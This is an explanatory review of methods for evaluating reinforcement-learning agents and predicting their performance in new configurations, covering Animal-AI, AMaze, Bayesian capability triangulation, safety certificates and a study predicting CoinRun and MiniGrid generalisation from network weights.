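A low score in a new configuration doesn't show which skill the agent lacks. Animal-AI is a 3D arena in which researchers can recreate experiments from animal psychology with food, walls, ramps, tunnels and movable boxes. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) explains how such experiments isolate an ability. The subject must already meet the task's basic requirements, such as being able to move around and wanting food. Success must depend on the ability under study, and the experimenter must remove other cues, such as the smell of food in a maze.

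One task is a maze with eight arms and food at the end of each. An agent that keeps returning to empty arms probably doesn't remember where it has been, even if it eventually finds all the food. Its path is therefore better evidence of its memory than its reward is.

Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, tested several agents on 900 tasks in ten groups. These include fetching food in an open arena, keeping track of hidden food, comparing quantities and using objects as tools. Each group has 30 tasks, each in three variants. The table compares each agent's odds of passing (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) with those of random play. The last column shows where the agent placed, or would have placed, among 64 in an earlier competition.

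| Agent | Odds of passing relative to random play | Place among 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 6 to 10 (on some of the tasks) | 47 | not ranked |
| Trrrrr, competition winner | 22 | 1st |
| ironbar, runner-up | 22 | 2nd |
| DreamerV3 | 6.5 | 25th |
| Hand-written rules | 6.2 | 27th |
| Random play | 1 | 60th |
| PPO | 0.6 | 61st |

PPO's result isn't significantly different from random play. This is surprisingly poor because Voudouris and colleagues had trained PPO and DreamerV3 on one variant of every task, so a third of the test tasks were familiar. The developers of Trrrrr and ironbar, by contrast, had no access to the test tasks until their agents were finished.

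Trrrrr and ironbar also used PPO, in customised versions, so these results don't show that PPO is unsuitable for such tasks. Their developers designed their own series of training worlds. ironbar trained for 20 million steps, compared with 25 million for the ordinary PPO agent, so the amount of training can't explain the difference. The training worlds may explain much of it, although both competition agents also received sharper images.

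The agent with hand-written rules offers an easy way to check whether a test requires the ability it is named after. It sends out rays to detect objects and heads for the food. It did fairly well in a group of tasks called "Internal Modelling", where the lights go out for a while and the agent supposedly has to remember its surroundings. The 2019 version of Animal-AI simulates this by turning the camera image black. If the newer version works the same way, an agent that uses rays may still detect objects while the lights are out, and so not need to remember where they are.

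Success rates can also understate what an agent has learned. An agent that makes the right choice at 90% of junctions will get through ten junctions without a mistake only 35% of the time. In *AMaze* (Godin-Dubois, Miras and Kononova, 2024), agents follow signs through mazes, and some of the signs are misleading. The paper tested the agents on 18 mazes of varying difficulty and also checked their choice for every input they could receive. Agents trained with PPO were better at following honest signs, while agents trained with A2C, a related algorithm, were better at resisting misleading ones, a difference that success rates alone would not have shown.

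The share of inputs that agents handled correctly poorly predicted how many mazes they solved. A2C agents trained on a single maze design handled a median of 74% of inputs correctly but solved a median of only 34% of mazes. Those trained on mazes that a person chose handled 72% correctly and solved 51%. One likely reason is that the test of all inputs includes many that rarely or never occur in a real maze.

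### Which analyses predict performance in new configurations?

An analysis predicts performance if, once fitted to some results, it can forecast others more accurately than a simple baseline, such as the agent's average score. By this standard, the analyses of ForageWorld agents are only descriptive so far. The regression on patch choices and the decoding of positions reveal patterns in familiar kinds of arena, but nobody has used them to forecast how an agent would do with fewer cows. Testing agents on simplified games measures their performance in those games and exposes weaknesses, but it doesn't forecast scores in other configurations. Latent policy gradients did predict the preferences of agents whose training histories were left out of the fit, but only in one kind of maze.

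The best evidence for predicting success from abilities comes from Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*. They analysed 68 agents from the Animal-AI competition on 69 simple tasks. They described each task by the size, distance and position of the food, and estimated each agent's navigation ability, visual ability, preference for left or right, and unexplained variability. Leaving out that variability, their model is roughly

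chance of success = chance of navigating well enough × chance of seeing well enough

The two chances are multiplied because good eyesight can't make up for an inability to reach the food. If they are 90% and 50%, the agent succeeds 45% of the time.

Burden and colleagues held out a random 20% of the tasks, used ability profiles to predict each agent's results on them, and repeated this 15 times. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of tasks, the predictions were more accurate than using the agent's average success rate. The held-out tasks came from the same set as the others and varied in the same few ways, so the result shows that ability profiles can interpolate to unfamiliar tasks within that set, but doesn't show whether they work in a new kind of world.

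In another experiment, one team invented 30 artificial agents and a second team worked out their abilities from their results. The second team described about three quarters of the agents correctly. It failed to spot "fraudsters", which seemed to understand that hidden objects still exist but were only going to where they had last seen the food. The model still predicted success on held-out tasks better than average scores did. A profile can therefore predict well within a set of tests and still name the wrong ability, and that mistake would matter in a world where the food moves while it is hidden.

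Subramanian and colleagues propose a different analysis for tasks where an agent must reach a goal without entering a forbidden area. They use expert demonstrations to train a network, called a certificate, whose output should fall steadily as the agent gets closer to the goal and be negative in forbidden areas. They then run other agents on new tasks and count how often their paths break these rules. Agents with fewer violations solved more of the new tasks.

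This helps find the step where an agent went wrong. But the tester has to run the agent in the new tasks to count its violations, and by then also knows whether it succeeded. The certificate would save effort only if violations in a few tasks could predict success in many others. The certificate also requires expert demonstrations, a world without randomness, and a series of tasks that change in a regular way, such as a goal that moves one unit to the left each time. The mathematical guarantee covers the demonstrations, not the agents being tested.

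*Leveraging weights signals*, published in November 2025, tries to predict how well an agent will generalise without running it. The researchers trained 3,000 CoinRun agents on 20 levels each and tested every agent on 500 unseen levels. They trained a second network to predict an agent's average reward on unseen levels from its weights. One version received all the weights, arranged like an image, and another received summary statistics for each layer, such as the variance and the largest value. They did the same with agents from MiniGrid. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

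| Input to the predictor | MiniGrid | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.941 | 0.423 |
| Summary statistics | 0.885 | 0.568 |

A correlation of 0.568 means that the predictions account for about a third of the variation between agents (0.568² ≈ 0.32). They could help pick promising agents from a large batch but are far too inaccurate for judging a single one. The MiniGrid results look much better, but that test was easier. MiniGrid had so few layouts that the researchers added random noise to the observations to make the test environments new, so some agents may have been tested on a slightly altered version of their training layout.

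The paper doesn't compare its predictions with ones based on each agent's training return, which is the obvious alternative. The CoinRun agents trained for only 150,000 steps, so some had probably learned much more than others, and those would tend to score higher on both familiar and unfamiliar levels. The weights may therefore show how much an agent has learned but little about how well it generalises. Without this comparison, the experiment can't show that the weights are more informative than the reward curve.

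The researchers also changed PPO to favour weights with a high predicted score. On average, 30 agents trained this way did better on unseen levels than 30 ordinary PPO agents, which suggests that the predictor had learned something useful. However, the researchers tried several strengths for this change and kept the one that improved generalisation most, and they don't say whether they used separate levels to choose it.

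There is little reason to expect a predictor from one environment to work in another. The researchers trained a separate predictor for each environment and never tested either on agents from the other. The most informative statistics for MiniGrid came from all three layers of the agents' small networks, while none of those for CoinRun came from the first layer. A new environment would therefore probably need its own collection of trained and tested agents, which for CoinRun meant 1.5 million pairings of an agent with an unseen level. Even then, the predictor would only be trained to forecast scores on new levels from the same generator.
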